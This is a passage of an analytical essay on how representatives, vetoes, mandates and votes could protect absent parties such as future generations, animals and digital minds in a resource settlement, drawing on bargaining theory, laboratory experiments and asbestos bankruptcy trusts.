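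Votes work similarly. In one of Serrano's examples, a party with 90 of the 100 seats in a parliament faces five parties with two seats each, and the small parties have no power because their votes never decide anything. In another, two parties have 48 seats each and four have one each. Each one-seat party has a tenth of the power because the large parties compete for its vote. The power of a trustee with a vote but no veto would likewise depend on rivalry between A and B.

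### A veto against a final offer

Nash's rule assumes that the parties are equally skilled and that none of them controls the agenda. In practice A and B might draft the settlement together and present it to the trustee as final. A refusal would leave C with nothing, so a trustee who wants the most for C should accept one unit, and A and B, knowing this, should offer no more. The standard theory of such offers makes exactly this prediction, even when the person who receives the offer can block it. (In the laboratory people tend to offer and demand a good deal more.)

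The trustee may do better if A and B can raise their offer after a refusal and do not know the minimum the trustee would accept. In the theory of a patient seller who makes repeated offers to a buyer, the seller soon lowers the price because the buyer can refuse and wait. By the same logic, A and B might end up offering close to the highest minimum they think the trustee could have.

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that this fails for some kinds of settlement. Suppose the blocs want to develop all of an untouched region and need the consent of a trustee for its animals. The trustee may think that developing 40 per cent would be best for the animals, or 70 per cent, and the blocs do not know which. If the blocs asked for 100 per cent and fell back to 80 after a refusal, a trustee who preferred 70 would wait for the 80.

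The blocs open by proposing just under 40. A trustee who prefers 40 accepts, but one who prefers 70 refuses because it finds 40 no better than 100. From the refusal, the blocs learn that the trustee prefers 70, and they can then credibly insist on 100. The blocs benefit from this method if they think there is at least a two-thirds chance that the trustee prefers 70. The method depends on the trustee wanting an intermediate amount, so it would not work in the plain division of 100 units, where C always benefits from more.

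### Tying the trustee's hands

A better defence against a final offer is to make the trustee unable to accept a bad one. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that bargaining power is often "the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who sends an agent to negotiate. A board of directors has authorised the agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

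A legislature could do the same for C by ordering the trustee to refuse any settlement that gives C fewer than 30 units. A and B, who need the trustee's signature, must then either offer C 30 or fight. They would still gain 20 together by agreeing, so the outcome is 40 for A, 30 for B and 30 for C. The mandate also protects C against a final offer of one unit, since the trustee can no longer accept it.

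Schelling noted that this works only if the other side knows about the instructions and believes that nobody can change them in time. It also matters who moves first. If A and B have already passed laws that forbid them to give C more than 5 units, a mandate of 30 only ensures that the talks fail. People can also renegotiate a commitment. In another of Schelling's examples, the buyer bets a third party that they will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if they do. The seller can undo this by paying the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

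For C, the third party is whoever wrote the mandate. A and B could offer the legislature some of the 30 units in return for a lower floor, and the wards could not object. Schelling suggests placing the bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would be impractical. A mandate that several countries' legislatures must all agree to change would be hard to renegotiate for the same reason.

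The trustee may also have interests of their own. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* looks at a seller who wants a contract with an intermediary both to motivate the intermediary and to put pressure on the buyer. If the seller knew what the buyer would pay, the contract would only need to demand that price. When the seller does not know, a minimum price combined with a share of the proceeds keeps much of the advantage. A trustee might likewise have a fixed minimum to secure and some reward for exceeding it, though it would be odd to take the reward out of C's share.

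A floor is also of little use if the trustee cannot tell what a settlement gives C. A treaty on the long-term future would run to thousands of pages, and A and B would know far more about its effects than the trustee did. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a proposer who picks one policy from several that only he has seen, and a responder who may be unable to judge it. In the paper's example, the proposer has eight policies to choose from and the responder has a one in four chance of understanding the proposal. The proposer offers something good for both sides about 84 per cent of the time, but only 34 per cent of proposals pass. The responder has to be wary because, if she trusted every proposal, she would soon receive bad ones.

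In the example, the proposer gains 0.58 on average and the responder 0.10. If the proposer could commit to offering only policies that benefit both, the averages would rise to 1.47 and 0.53. Choosing a policy at random would give the proposer 0.90 and the responder 1.03. So if A and B need the trustee's consent, they have a selfish reason to let the trustee see the drafting or to pay for the trustee's experts. The model also supports firm mandates in one respect, because a responder who commits in advance to rejecting some acceptable proposals can push the proposer towards better ones.

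### How high the floor can go

A and B can get 30 and 20 without any agreement, so together they will never accept less than 50. Any floor for C up to 50 can therefore succeed, although at exactly 50 the blocs gain nothing from agreeing. At 51 they prefer to fight, and C gets nothing. The limit is lower if the blocs can bypass the trustee. If doing so uses up 12 units, a floor of 30 would lead them to settle without the trustee and share the remaining 88.

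Whoever writes the mandate will not know these limits exactly. Suppose the blocs' fallbacks might add up to 40, 50 or 60, each equally likely, and that the blocs accept any floor that leaves them at least as well off as a fight. A floor of 40 always succeeds, so C gets 40. A floor of 50 succeeds two times in three, which gives C an average of 33.3, and a floor of 60 succeeds one time in three, which gives C an average of 20. The lowest of these floors is best for C, even before counting any harm from a war.

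Now suppose C's impartial share is 80 units, which is plausible given how many digital minds a little energy could support. No veto can secure that share while the blocs' fallbacks are 30 and 20, however well anyone drafts the mandate, because A and B would have to share 20 units when fighting would bring them 50. Their combined fallbacks must fall to 20 or less. If an outside power reserved 60 units for C, and the fallbacks shrank in proportion to 12 and 8, A and B could accept a floor of 80, which would leave them exactly what fighting would. Without a mandate, the reserve would have to be 76 for Nash's rule to bring C up to 80. A more destructive war would also lower the blocs' fallbacks, but nobody acting for C should want one.

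An impartial share of one third is much easier to secure. A mandate of 33.3 is well within the limit of 50. A consent right combined with a reserve of 20 units is also well within it, since this too yields 33.3 under Nash's rule.

### One seat or eight

So far C has counted as one party, whether it has ten members or a billion, and Nash's rule does not adjust for the number. Kıbrıs lists scale invariance among the rule's defining conditions, which means that multiplying one party's satisfaction by any positive number leaves the division unchanged. If every unit did C a billion times as much good, C would still get 16.7.

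Giving C more seats does increase its share. If C has eight trustees, each with a consent right, ten parties share the surplus of 50. Each gains 5, so C's trustees get 40 between them, while A gets 35 and B gets 25. With *k* seats, C gets 50*k*/(*k* + 2). Four seats would give C a third of all the resources, and it could not get more than 50 however many seats it had.

This is an example of the joint-bargaining paradox, which the economist John Harsanyi described in 1977. People usually form groups to bargain more effectively, but where everyone must agree, joining a group can leave them worse off. If C's eight trustees merged into one delegation, C's share would fall from 40 to 16.7, and A and B would gain 11.7 each. The two blocs would also lose by merging. If A and B formed one delegation and negotiated with a single trustee, Nash's rule would split the surplus in half, and C would get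 25 instead of 16.7.

Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player and derive the paradox from Nash's rule. They explain that merging reduces several "rights to talk" to one. They also show that merging can benefit a coalition when the deal does not need everyone's agreement. If A and B needed only one of the eight trustees to sign, they could play the trustees off against one another until one agreed to sign in return for almost nothing. Uniting the trustees in one delegation would restore C's veto.

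In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) examines what happens if people keep their rights to talk after joining a group, so that larger groups have more chances to make proposals. In a three-player example, two players can each expect about 1.135 if they bargain separately. If they bargain as a unit without keeping those rights, each can expect only 1.125, and this loss from joining together is the Harsanyi paradox. If they keep their rights, each can expect 1.167 as a unit, and the outsider loses.

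Under Vidal-Puga's formula, even a trustee with no power can gain by joining a bloc. Suppose C's trustee has no consent right but joins bloc B's delegation and brings a right to propose. B's side then has a two-in-three chance of making the proposal. Of the 100 units, A gets 46.7, B 49.2 and C 4.2. B and C both get more than they would if C had stayed out, although C adds nothing to any coalition.

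This is the only case in which a trustee without the power to refuse gains anything. It depends on A accepting a procedure that takes the number of players into account, and A would have good reason to object, since it loses 8.3 units. Vidal-Puga accepts that his solution breaks the rule that players who contribute nothing get nothing, but argues that such players may still have bargaining power.

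*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of solutions that differ in how much a group's size counts. In each, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to some power, alpha. If alpha is 0, size does not matter and C counts as one party. If alpha is 1, bargaining power is proportional to size. If C has eight times as many members as each bloc, it gets 16.7 when alpha is 0, 29.3 when alpha is one half and 40 when alpha is 1.

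The terms of a bargain also depend on how each side makes its internal decisions. In *Group Bargaining*, Yoo and Sethi (2024) study how the rules within each of two countries negotiating a treaty affect its power against the other. Eight trustees would be in a different bargaining position if they decided by majority vote than if each held a veto.

None of these theories determines how many seats C should have. A trustee for animals could ask for one seat, one for each species, or one for each animal. If seats followed numbers, digital minds could increase their share by copying themselves. Nash's symmetry condition requires equal treatment for parties in equal positions, but somebody first has to decide who the parties are. A and B will prefer C to have a single seat. A designer who gives C eight seats because eight yield 40 units has already made a moral judgement that C ought to have about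 40, and someone has to make a judgement of this kind before the bargaining starts.

### What depends on the linear model

Two of the conclusions hold well beyond the linear case. If selfish blocs lose nothing by settling without C, C's interests do not affect what they agree, whatever the shape of anyone's satisfaction function. No mandate can make A and B accept a deal that is worse for them than no deal. The bypass cost limits C in the same way, as long as A and B can compensate each other freely.

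The exact shares are less robust, because the equal gains depend on payoffs being linear. Nash's rule tends to favour a party when the others dislike risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating its import tariff with the European Union before joining. If both sides' payoffs are linear in the tariff, they agree on half the highest possible rate. If the country's payoff instead rises with the square root of the tariff, they agree on a third.

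The effect on C could be large. A trustee anxious not to come away with nothing might value C's units by their square root, and C would then get 10 units instead of 16.7. If A and B valued their gains by the square root while the trustee stayed linear, C would get 25. Linear satisfaction over a single kind of unit also leaves out trades between parties who want different things, as when Tomasik's ecologists give up insects they would hardly miss. Such trades could help C while leaving the blocs almost as well off.

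The ceiling of 50 on C's share depends on the blocs' attitudes to risk. Suppose the winner of a fight would take all 50 surviving units and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so A expects 30 units on average and B expects 20. If both blocs valued units by their square root, A would accept 18 for certain rather than fight, and B would accept 8. A mandate could then give C up to 74. Blocs that would rather gamble on total victory than share would demand more than 50 between them, which would lower C's ceiling.

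## What do experiments show when the absent have no say, a speaker or a vote?

Bargaining theory predicts that C gets nothing if A and B are selfish and can settle without it. Most people are less selfish than that. In the dictator game, one side decides alone how much of a sum to give to another. Studies cited in *I Share, if You Share* (Schwaninger, 2019) found that teams give other teams between 10.8 and 25.6 per cent on average. Experimenters have tested how this generosity changes when the givers must also bargain with one another, and whether it grows when somebody speaks or votes for the people left out.

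### A third player who can only wait

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and a second player, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Güth and van Damme (1993), in *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, added a third player who made no decisions. They recruited 216 undergraduates at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, most of them economics students. The proposer divided 120 points among all three players and had to give each at least 5. If the responder refused, all three got nothing.

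The experimenters varied what the responder could see before deciding. When responders saw all three shares, proposers in the later rounds gave them about 40 points, gave the third player about 10, and kept about 70. When responders saw only their own share, the third player's share fell almost to the minimum of 5, and the proposer kept most of the difference. When responders saw only the third player's share, they got very little, less than the third player did.

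Proposers evidently gave to players whose shares were visible to the responder, who held the veto. Güth and van Damme concluded that fairness is a social norm that people obey when somebody can check on them. The third player received about 5 points more, or 4 per cent of the total, when the responder could see that player's share.

Responders could have done more for the third player by refusing unfair proposals, but experienced responders never refused purely for the third player's sake. Of the 39 refusals in 540 plays, 23 came when the responder could see only the third player's share. Even then, responders seem to have used that share to guess their own, taking a very low figure as a sign that the proposer was greedy and a high one as a sign that the proposer was pretending to be generous. Bloc B is in much the same position, since it could block A's proposals for C's benefit, but the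 Tilburg students used that power only for themselves.

Kagel and Wolfe (2000), in *Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games*, tested whether responders care what a refusal does to a bystander. A proposer divided $15 among three people, and a random draw then decided which of the other two could refuse. A refusal left the proposer and the responder with nothing, while the bystander received a consolation prize of $0, $1, $3 or $12, depending on the session. Responders refused 21 per cent of offers when there was no prize and about the same proportion when the prize was $12. They reacted mainly to their own share, turning down 80 per cent of offers below $2.50 but only 12 per cent of the rest. It also made no difference when, in further sessions, a refusal cost the bystander money. If governments behave like these players, a bloc deciding whether to walk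 out of the talks will give little thought to the animals on the disputed land.

An experiment by Okada and Riedl is even closer to a settlement without C. *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Riedl and Výrašteková, 2002) summarises it. Proposers could exclude one of the other two players from the bargaining, and readily did so when it paid. The remaining player did not punish them for it.

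### Generosity that depends on the other bargainer

The outsider fared better in Schwaninger's experiment. Two people negotiated, with no fixed order of offers, over how to divide a sum between themselves and a third person who took no part. If they failed to agree, they got nothing. The bargainers took equal shares more than 90 per cent of the time, and in most cases the outsider got either nothing or exactly a third.

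Participants also made some sharing choices alone, and these predicted fairly well how much they gave on average when negotiating. But in the negotiation, they gave only if their partner was willing to give the same amount.

Schwaninger explains this with a model of fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In the model, people dislike having less than others (with strength alpha) and dislike having more (with strength beta, which is below 1 and no greater than alpha). Suppose the two bargainers have equal shares and the outsider has less. If one bargainer alone gives the outsider one unit, she loses that unit, her lead over the outsider shrinks by two, and she falls one behind her partner. With three players, her satisfaction changes by −1 + beta − alpha/2. This is always negative because beta is below 1, so she never gives alone.

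If each bargainer gives half a unit, her lead over the outsider shrinks by 1.5 and she stays level with her partner. Her satisfaction then changes by −0.5 + 0.75 × beta, which is positive if beta is above two-thirds. Two bargainers who both feel this strongly will keep giving until all three shares are equal, while two who both feel less strongly will give nothing. Schwaninger saw these two results most often.

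Goodwill in one bloc may therefore not be enough to help C. Suppose many people in bloc B care about C but few in bloc A do. B could give C some of its 50 units, but may refuse if that would leave A ahead. So a trustee might do better to ask both blocs for equal contributions than to rely on the more generous one.

### A speaker for later groups

A team led by Yoshio Kamijo at Kochi University of Technology in Japan designed a game in which the absent party is the groups that play later. Students played in groups of three, one group after another. The first group could take 3600 yen or 2700 yen, which it then divided among its members. If it took 3600, both options shrank by 900 yen for every later group. If it took 2700, the sustainable option, the next group faced the same choice as the first. Five groups that always took the smaller payment would earn 13,500 yen in total, while five that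 always took the larger one would earn 9,000, and the fifth would get nothing.

The team ran twelve chains of five deciding groups. In seven of the chains, the team randomly chose one member of each group as the speaker and told them to negotiate on behalf of the groups that followed. Groups without a speaker chose the sustainable option 7 times out of 25 (28 per cent), and groups with a speaker chose it 21 times out of 35 (60 per cent).

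The speakers also changed the minds of others in their groups. At the end of the discussion, 54 per cent of these other members favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of members in groups without a speaker. About 30 per cent of the speakers departed from their role and ended up favouring the larger payment.

This is the best evidence that a right to speak can help people who have no power, but it comes from a small experiment. Each group could see on a whiteboard what the earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so one early decision could influence the four that followed. The 60 decisions are therefore weaker evidence than 60 independent ones, and the main statistical test did not account for this. A second analysis, which took account of each group's place in the chain and the size of its payments, found a similar effect but still rested on twelve chains. The experimenters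 add that students in Japan may feel pressure to play a role assigned by a professor, and that participants could see later players in the waiting room. In the talks between A and B, by contrast, nobody will meet the people of the next millennium.

The speaker also had more power than a trustee with only a right to be heard. Speakers took part in the decision like the other two members. A group that failed to agree within ten minutes earned nothing, so a stubborn speaker could have cost the others money. But the speaker's pay came out of the group's earnings, and with an equal split, each sustainable choice cost the speaker 300 yen. A trustee on a fixed salary would not have this incentive to choose unsustainably.

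Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) found in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* that players were more willing to preserve a shared resource when they had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it themselves in the next round. The effect did not appear when the experimenters played sounds of people chatting, perhaps because players then imagined a larger group and thought they were less likely to benefit.

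Some of the speaker's effect may have come from better discussion. Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Imaginary future generations*, searched the recordings from Kochi again for "icebreakers", people who opened the conversation unprompted and from a neutral standpoint. Groups with an icebreaker, a speaker or both raised a wider range of ideas and chose the sustainable option more often. Groups with a speaker also talked for nearly six minutes on average, and the others for three and a half. A good chair might therefore achieve part of what the speaker did.

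### Failure in Dhaka

The Kochi team also measured how much participants cared about other people's payoffs. When all three members of a group were "prosocial", meaning they preferred equal or jointly high payoffs, the group chose the sustainable option about half the time with or without a speaker. The speaker made a difference in the less generous groups. If that pattern held generally, speakers would be most useful where most people put themselves first.

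Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo ran the game in Bangladesh and found no such pattern. Their 2017 paper, *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*, reports that rural participants chose the sustainable option much more often than people in Dhaka, the capital, where having a speaker didn't help. Their 2023 paper, *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and a potential resolution*, gives the Dhaka figures. Groups without a speaker chose the sustainable option 13 times out of 42 (31 per cent), and groups with one, whom the experimenters called the "minister of future", chose it 12 times out of 42 (29 per cent).

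The people in Dhaka came from a wide range of occupations, and about 77 per cent of them were not prosocial, compared with about 40 per cent of the students in Kochi. Groups with no prosocial members chose the sustainable option 12 per cent of the time without a speaker and 4 per cent of the time with one. The Kochi speakers may have succeeded because most of their listeners already had some sympathy to appeal to. The Kochi result may also have been partly luck, since each experiment had so few chains.

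Shahrier and colleagues then tested a more demanding procedure. The three members of each group first imagined belonging to the next group and discussed what they would ask of the group before them. They then returned to their own position and made their choice. If the choice differed from the request, they settled the matter by anonymous majority vote. Of the 48 groups, 39 (81 per cent) chose the sustainable option.

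That is far higher than 31 per cent, but these sessions differed from the others in more than the role-play. The team ran them in 2016, more than a year after the others, and only these sessions had the extra discussion and the vote. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) tested the same role-play on 97 people who decided alone, with no discussion or vote. Each of them faced 36 versions of the choice. Participants chose the sustainable option 34 per cent of the time without the role-play and 45 per cent with it. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the role-play group happened to have fewer prosocial people. But when they compared the two groups person by person, the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.07).

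Qin, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Does future framing affect people’s contribution to climate change mitigation?*, found similarly modest gains in an online experiment. Some of their 1,003 participants imagined living in 2060 and asked the present generation for a donation. Others took an imaginary trip to the future or wrote a letter to a child who would be alive in 2060. All three exercises raised donations to an environmental organisation by 18 to 20 per cent.

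These experiments belong to a research programme called Future Design. A 2026 paper, *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*, explains that the programme tries to bring out people's capacity to feel good about putting future generations ahead of short-term gains. If the method works, A and B give C more because they now want to. Their bargaining position is unchanged, and a bloc that expects to lose 10 units from the exercise can decline to take part.

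How much people will sacrifice also depends on whom they think they are helping. In 2025, *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reported two preregistered experiments, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, that used the same kind of dilemma as the Kochi game. One divided people into arbitrary groups and the other compared Japan with China. In both, people chose more sustainably when they believed future members of their own group would benefit, and more selfishly when they believed outsiders would. A speaker for the future citizens of bloc A would therefore find it easier to persuade A's negotiators than a speaker for everyone who will ever live would. None of these experiments cast animals or digital minds as the later players, and most people would presumably treat both as outsiders.

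### Votes on behalf of the absent

If speech is unreliable, a designer might give the absent some votes. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, tried this at Kochi with the same payments as in the original game. Their 144 students voted separately, without discussion, and could not tell who else was in their group of three. The experiment compared three voting rules. Under ordinary voting, each member had one vote. Under proxy voting, one member had a second vote to cast on behalf of later groups, and under two-ballot voting, all three did.

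Because the outcome depended on which students were grouped together, Katsuki and Hizen used a computer to regroup the real votes 50 million times under each rule. Groups chose the sustainable option 9.25 per cent of the time under ordinary voting, 14.66 per cent with one proxy vote and 17.11 per cent with two ballots each. All three figures are below the 28 per cent that Kochi groups had reached by talking face to face without a speaker, although the procedures also differed in other ways.

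The voters cast only about half of the proxy votes for the sustainable option. That was a larger share than it received of their own votes, but the designers had hoped it would receive all the proxy votes. The instructions let voters cast the proxy vote either way, and a win for the sustainable option would cost each of them 300 yen. The instructions also referred only to "subsequent groups", and Katsuki and Hizen think people might vote differently if told that the vote belonged to future generations.

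A rough calculation suggests that this misuse made the sustainable option less likely to win under either rule. The result under ordinary voting is about what we would expect if each vote independently had a 19 per cent chance of going to the sustainable option. Suppose people kept casting their own votes in this way but cast every proxy vote for the sustainable option. With one proxy vote, it would win about 28 per cent of the time, because three selfish votes would still defeat it. With three proxy votes, it would win about 73 per cent of the time, because three selfish votes could then only tie.

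Giving one person a proxy vote can also change how others vote. In *Hearing the voice of future generations*, Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo (2015) ran a simpler game in which two people voted on how to divide money between themselves and a third person, who represented the future and could not vote. They could choose an equal division or one that favoured the two voters. Half of those who had supported the equal division under ordinary voting switched to the one that favoured the voters when the other voter held a proxy vote for the third person. Perhaps they felt that the future person was now the other voter's responsibility.

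Katsuki and Hizen describe a related result from an online experiment with parents. When everyone had one vote, women with children under voting age supported larger donations to organisations that benefit future generations than other people did. That difference disappeared when parents got an extra vote to cast for their children. A trustee with one vote could similarly lead B's more sympathetic negotiators to stop raising C's interests themselves.

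Voting helped later players far more in a different game. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave successive groups of five people a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the five together took no more than a set limit, such as 50. Otherwise, the next group got nothing and the game ended. Without voting, most players took 10 units or fewer, but a minority usually took enough to push the group over the limit.

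Hauser and colleagues then had the players vote on how much to take, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. Suppose the proposals are 8, 10, 10, 20 and 20. If each person took what they proposed, they would take 68 units in total and destroy the pool. The median is 10, so under the vote they take 50 and the pool survives. Groups that voted this way nearly always stayed within the limit. Voting protected the pool less well when the result did not bind everyone in the group.

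Nobody in this game voted on behalf of the future. The vote preserved the pool because most players already wanted to preserve it, and the median rule stopped the others from ruining it. Katsuki and Hizen point out that their own game was harder, because players had no middle option between the selfish and sustainable choices, and the selfish choice only reduced later payments instead of ending the game. Most of their participants preferred to take the money, so they outvoted the generous minority. In a settlement over the future, a binding vote of citizens might help C if most citizens of A and B cared about C but their leaders did not. It would do little if most cared only about their own bloc's share.

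### Has anyone tested a trustee's veto?

None of these experiments gave a veto to someone acting for a passive party. The Tilburg responders came close, since they could have blocked a proposal that was unfair to the third player, but only by giving up their own share.

Riedl and Výrašteková instead gave both non-proposers a veto to use for themselves. In Vienna, 22 students each proposed how to divide 3000 points, worth about $20, between themselves and two responders. In one version, a single refusal left all three with nothing. Half of the proposers offered an equal split, by far the most common proposal. On average, proposers kept 43 per cent, so each responder was offered about 28 per cent, whereas the powerless third player in Tilburg got about 8 per cent. The veto may not account for the whole gap, because the experiments also differed in other ways (the Tilburg students played repeatedly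 and grew greedier with experience).

Responders in Vienna refused unequal proposals so often that the equal split earned proposers the most money on average, so proposers did not need to be kind to offer it. This fits the theory of vetoes fairly well, since Nash's rule gives each party a third when all three have a veto and would get nothing without an agreement.

About half of the Vienna responders based their decisions on the other responder's share as well as their own. Some would refuse an offer that gave the other too little and others one that gave the other too much, so C could not count on another veto-holder to take its side.

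A real trustee would have a veto, like the Vienna responders, and a client as passive as the third player in Tilburg, but these experiments tested the two features separately. People who reject an insulting offer to themselves may be less willing to reject one made to a stranger, especially if the refusal leaves the stranger with nothing. An experimenter could test this by paying the trustee a flat fee, with or without an instruction to refuse anything below a certain share, and by letting the other players pay to settle without consent.

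### Small stakes and student players

The sums in these games were small. A sustainable choice cost each student in Kochi 300 yen, or about $2.40. In Dhaka it cost each person about 75 US cents, roughly a ninth of an average household's daily income in Bangladesh. Shahen and colleagues cite a review of dictator games that found people become less willing to give as the stakes rise. A bloc that handed C a third of all long-lasting resources would give up far more than anyone has in a laboratory, so the experiments probably make C's prospects look better than they are.

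Relying on students probably has the same effect, judging by how much less generous the people in Dhaka were. (Hauser and colleagues recruited a more general group online.) The absent parties in these games were also humans, often fellow students, who would collect their money the same day. And most players were deciding about their own money, whereas negotiators for A and B would answer to governments or shareholders who expect them to get as much as possible.

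Publicity might have the opposite effect. Players in these games usually made their choices in private or in front of a few strangers, while a settlement between A and B would have a worldwide audience. The Tilburg proposers gave the third player more when the responder could see that player's share. But the responder could also reject the proposal, and publicity may help C less if the people watching cannot stop the deal.

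Experiments are usually a better guide to the difference between two arrangements than to the exact amounts people will give, because small stakes and unusual participants affect both arrangements alike. But even the difference can vary between groups. Adding a speaker for the absent to the same game doubled the rate of sustainable choices among students in Kochi but had no effect in Dhaka, and nobody has tried it on professional negotiators.

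## What happened when courts appointed representatives for people not yet harmed or born?

Since the 1980s, professional negotiators have divided money between present and future claimants in the bankruptcies of American companies that made or used asbestos. Asbestos fibres scar the lungs and cause cancer, but the disease can take up to forty years to appear. A bankrupt asbestos company owes money to people who are already ill and will owe more to people who fall ill later. Many of these future claimants do not know they breathed the dust, and a few may not have been born. Both groups draw on the same limited fund, so paying more to the first group leaves less for the second.

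By 2011, 60 trusts for asbestos victims held a total of about $37 billion, according to the GAO, the US government's audit office.

### What section 524(g) requires

Johns-Manville, once the dominant American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, although its assets of more than $2 billion were about twice its fixed debts. *Section 524(g) Without Compromise* (Brown, 2008) explains that the company feared a potentially limitless number of future lawsuits. To address this, Manville put money into a trust for present and future victims, and the court issued an injunction barring asbestos lawsuits against the company itself. Congress wrote this arrangement into the Bankruptcy Code as section 524(g) in 1994.

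The injunction takes a right to sue away from people who have no idea that they will need it, so Congress attached conditions:

- At least 75 per cent of the present claimants who vote must accept the plan.
- The court must appoint a legal representative to protect future claimants.
- The court must find the injunction fair to future claimants, given what the company and others contribute to the trust.
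- There must be reasonable assurance that the trust can pay similar present and future claims "in substantially the same manner".

The last condition requires claimants to be treated impartially. Someone who develops a cancer in 2040 should get the same proportion of their claim as someone who had the same cancer in 1994, however little bargaining power the later claimant had when others drew up the plan.

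The trustee, whom lawyers usually call the future claims representative, has more than a right to be heard but less than a formal veto. *In re Imerys Talc America* (Krause, 2022), a ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains that the representative can join the negotiations and object to unfair terms but cannot bind future claimants. A judge who agrees with an objection must refuse the injunction. Present claimants, by contrast, can block a plan themselves if more than a quarter of those voting reject it.

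The two groups also want different things from the trust. In Krause's account, people who are already ill care little whether the trust pays fraudulent claims, because the money is unlikely to run out before their turn. They may even prefer lax checks, which speed up payment, while future claimants need strict checks so that enough money is left for them.

### How the Manville Trust ran short

In 1986 Manville told its creditors to expect 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the life of the trust, and said there should be enough money to pay them all in full. The funding assumed 100,000 claims worth $25,000 each, according to Tung's *The Future Claims Representative in Mass Tort Bankruptcy*.

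The trust opened in 1988 with about $2.2 billion. In Senate testimony, *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*, its chief financial officer, Lederer (2005), said that more than 100,000 claims arrived within twelve months. In 1990 a court ruled that the trust could not pay everyone in full, and payments stopped until 1995 for all but the most urgent cases. The trust then paid 10 per cent of each claim's value, cutting this to 5 per cent in 2001. By the end of September 2005 it had received 691,786 claims.

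Under the rules the trust adopted in 2002, a claim for mesothelioma, a cancer closely linked to asbestos, had a standard value of $350,000. The trust paid 5 per cent of that, so the claimant got $17,500. Someone with the same cancer who settled with the trust in 1989 was due the full agreed value. Austern (2002) told the Senate that the trust had paid over $2.9 billion to about 500,000 claimants, an average of about $5,800 each.

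The percentage is now 5.1, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Johns Manville*, a guide for prospective claimants. Motley Rice's *Johns Manville & Asbestos* puts total payments by 2026 at more than $5 billion, to over a million claimants. (Motley Rice is a claimants' firm, and some of its members advise the trust.) In 2024 the trust settled 13,572 claims for an average of about $3,650.

### Bad forecasts or weak representation?

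Future claimants did have a representative in the Manville bankruptcy. Krause notes that the court gave this person the same powers as a committee of creditors, and that a higher court upheld the decision in 1985. The trust still ran short within two years of opening, and part of the reason was that nobody could forecast the claims. Lederer's testimony gives the main estimates:

| Year | Forecaster | Claims expected |
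|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Alexander Walker | 45,000 by 2009 |
| 1986 | Manville's statement to creditors | 83,000 to 100,000 |
| 1993 | The trust's consultants | 302,000 |
| 1995 | The same consultants | 511,000 |
| 1997 | The same consultants | 550,000 |
| 2001 | The same consultants | 1,422,000 from 2001 on |
| 2005 | New consultants | 900,000 from 2005 on |

In 1993 a panel convened by the courts forecast 317,000 claims, close to the consultants' figure. Both forecasts were far too low. Cancer claims eventually ran 77 per cent above the consultants' forecast, and non-cancer claims 163 per cent above it. The panel had no obvious reason to favour present claimants, so its mistake looks honest. By 2001 the error had reversed, with non-cancer claims 22 per cent below the forecast.

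A stronger representative could still have protected future claimants from a bad forecast. Walker had warned in 1983 that total claims could pass 600,000 if many people with only minimal changes on their X-rays filed. Many did, and Lederer thinks the warning deserved more weight. At $25,000 each, 600,000 claims would have cost $15 billion, nearly seven times what the trust received. The true cost would have been lower because so many claimants were only mildly affected, but the gap was wide enough to justify caution.

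The Manville Trust could have been more cautious by paying part of each claim at first and topping it up later if few claims arrived. Underpayments are easier to correct, because a trust can send more money later but can hardly recover an overpayment from a claimant's family. Instead the trust started at 100 per cent, which put nearly all the risk of a bad forecast on the people who would fall ill later. With partial payments, though, some of the sick would have died waiting for the rest of their money. Lederer says there is no real alternative to relying on forecasts if present claimants are to receive any compensation in their lifetimes.

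The number of claims also depended on the trust's own rules. Lederer explains that cancers follow fairly predictably from exposure, whereas the number of other claims depends on what a trust will pay for and how closely it checks. These other claims grew more slowly when the trust began auditing X-rays, rose sharply after claimants settled a lawsuit over the audits in 1999, and plunged once the stricter rules of 2002 took full effect. A representative who had won strict checks at the beginning would have brought the number of claims closer to the low forecast, so bad luck in forecasting doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

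The restructured trust treats present and future claimants more evenly. It pays everyone a percentage of their claim, and since 2001 it has had forecasters give a range instead of a single figure. Future claimants also had separate lawyers in *In re Johns-Manville Corporation* (2002), the proceeding on the stricter rules.

Judges sometimes have an incentive to favour future claimants. In the bankruptcy of A.H. Robins, which made a harmful contraceptive, the Dalkon Shield, five experts' estimates of the claims' value ranged from $800 million to $7 billion. Tung points out that a judge who has approved a disputed estimate may want the trust to have money left when the last claimant arrives, since the estimate will then look correct. The easiest way to ensure this is to pay early claimants less.

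### Who chooses the representative?

Tung calls the representative "an agent without a principal". Future claimants cannot choose, instruct or dismiss the representative, and most will never learn what was done in their name. The judge appoints the representative, defines their powers and controls their fees. Tung argues that a judge who wants the company to survive will look for a "safe" candidate who wants the same.

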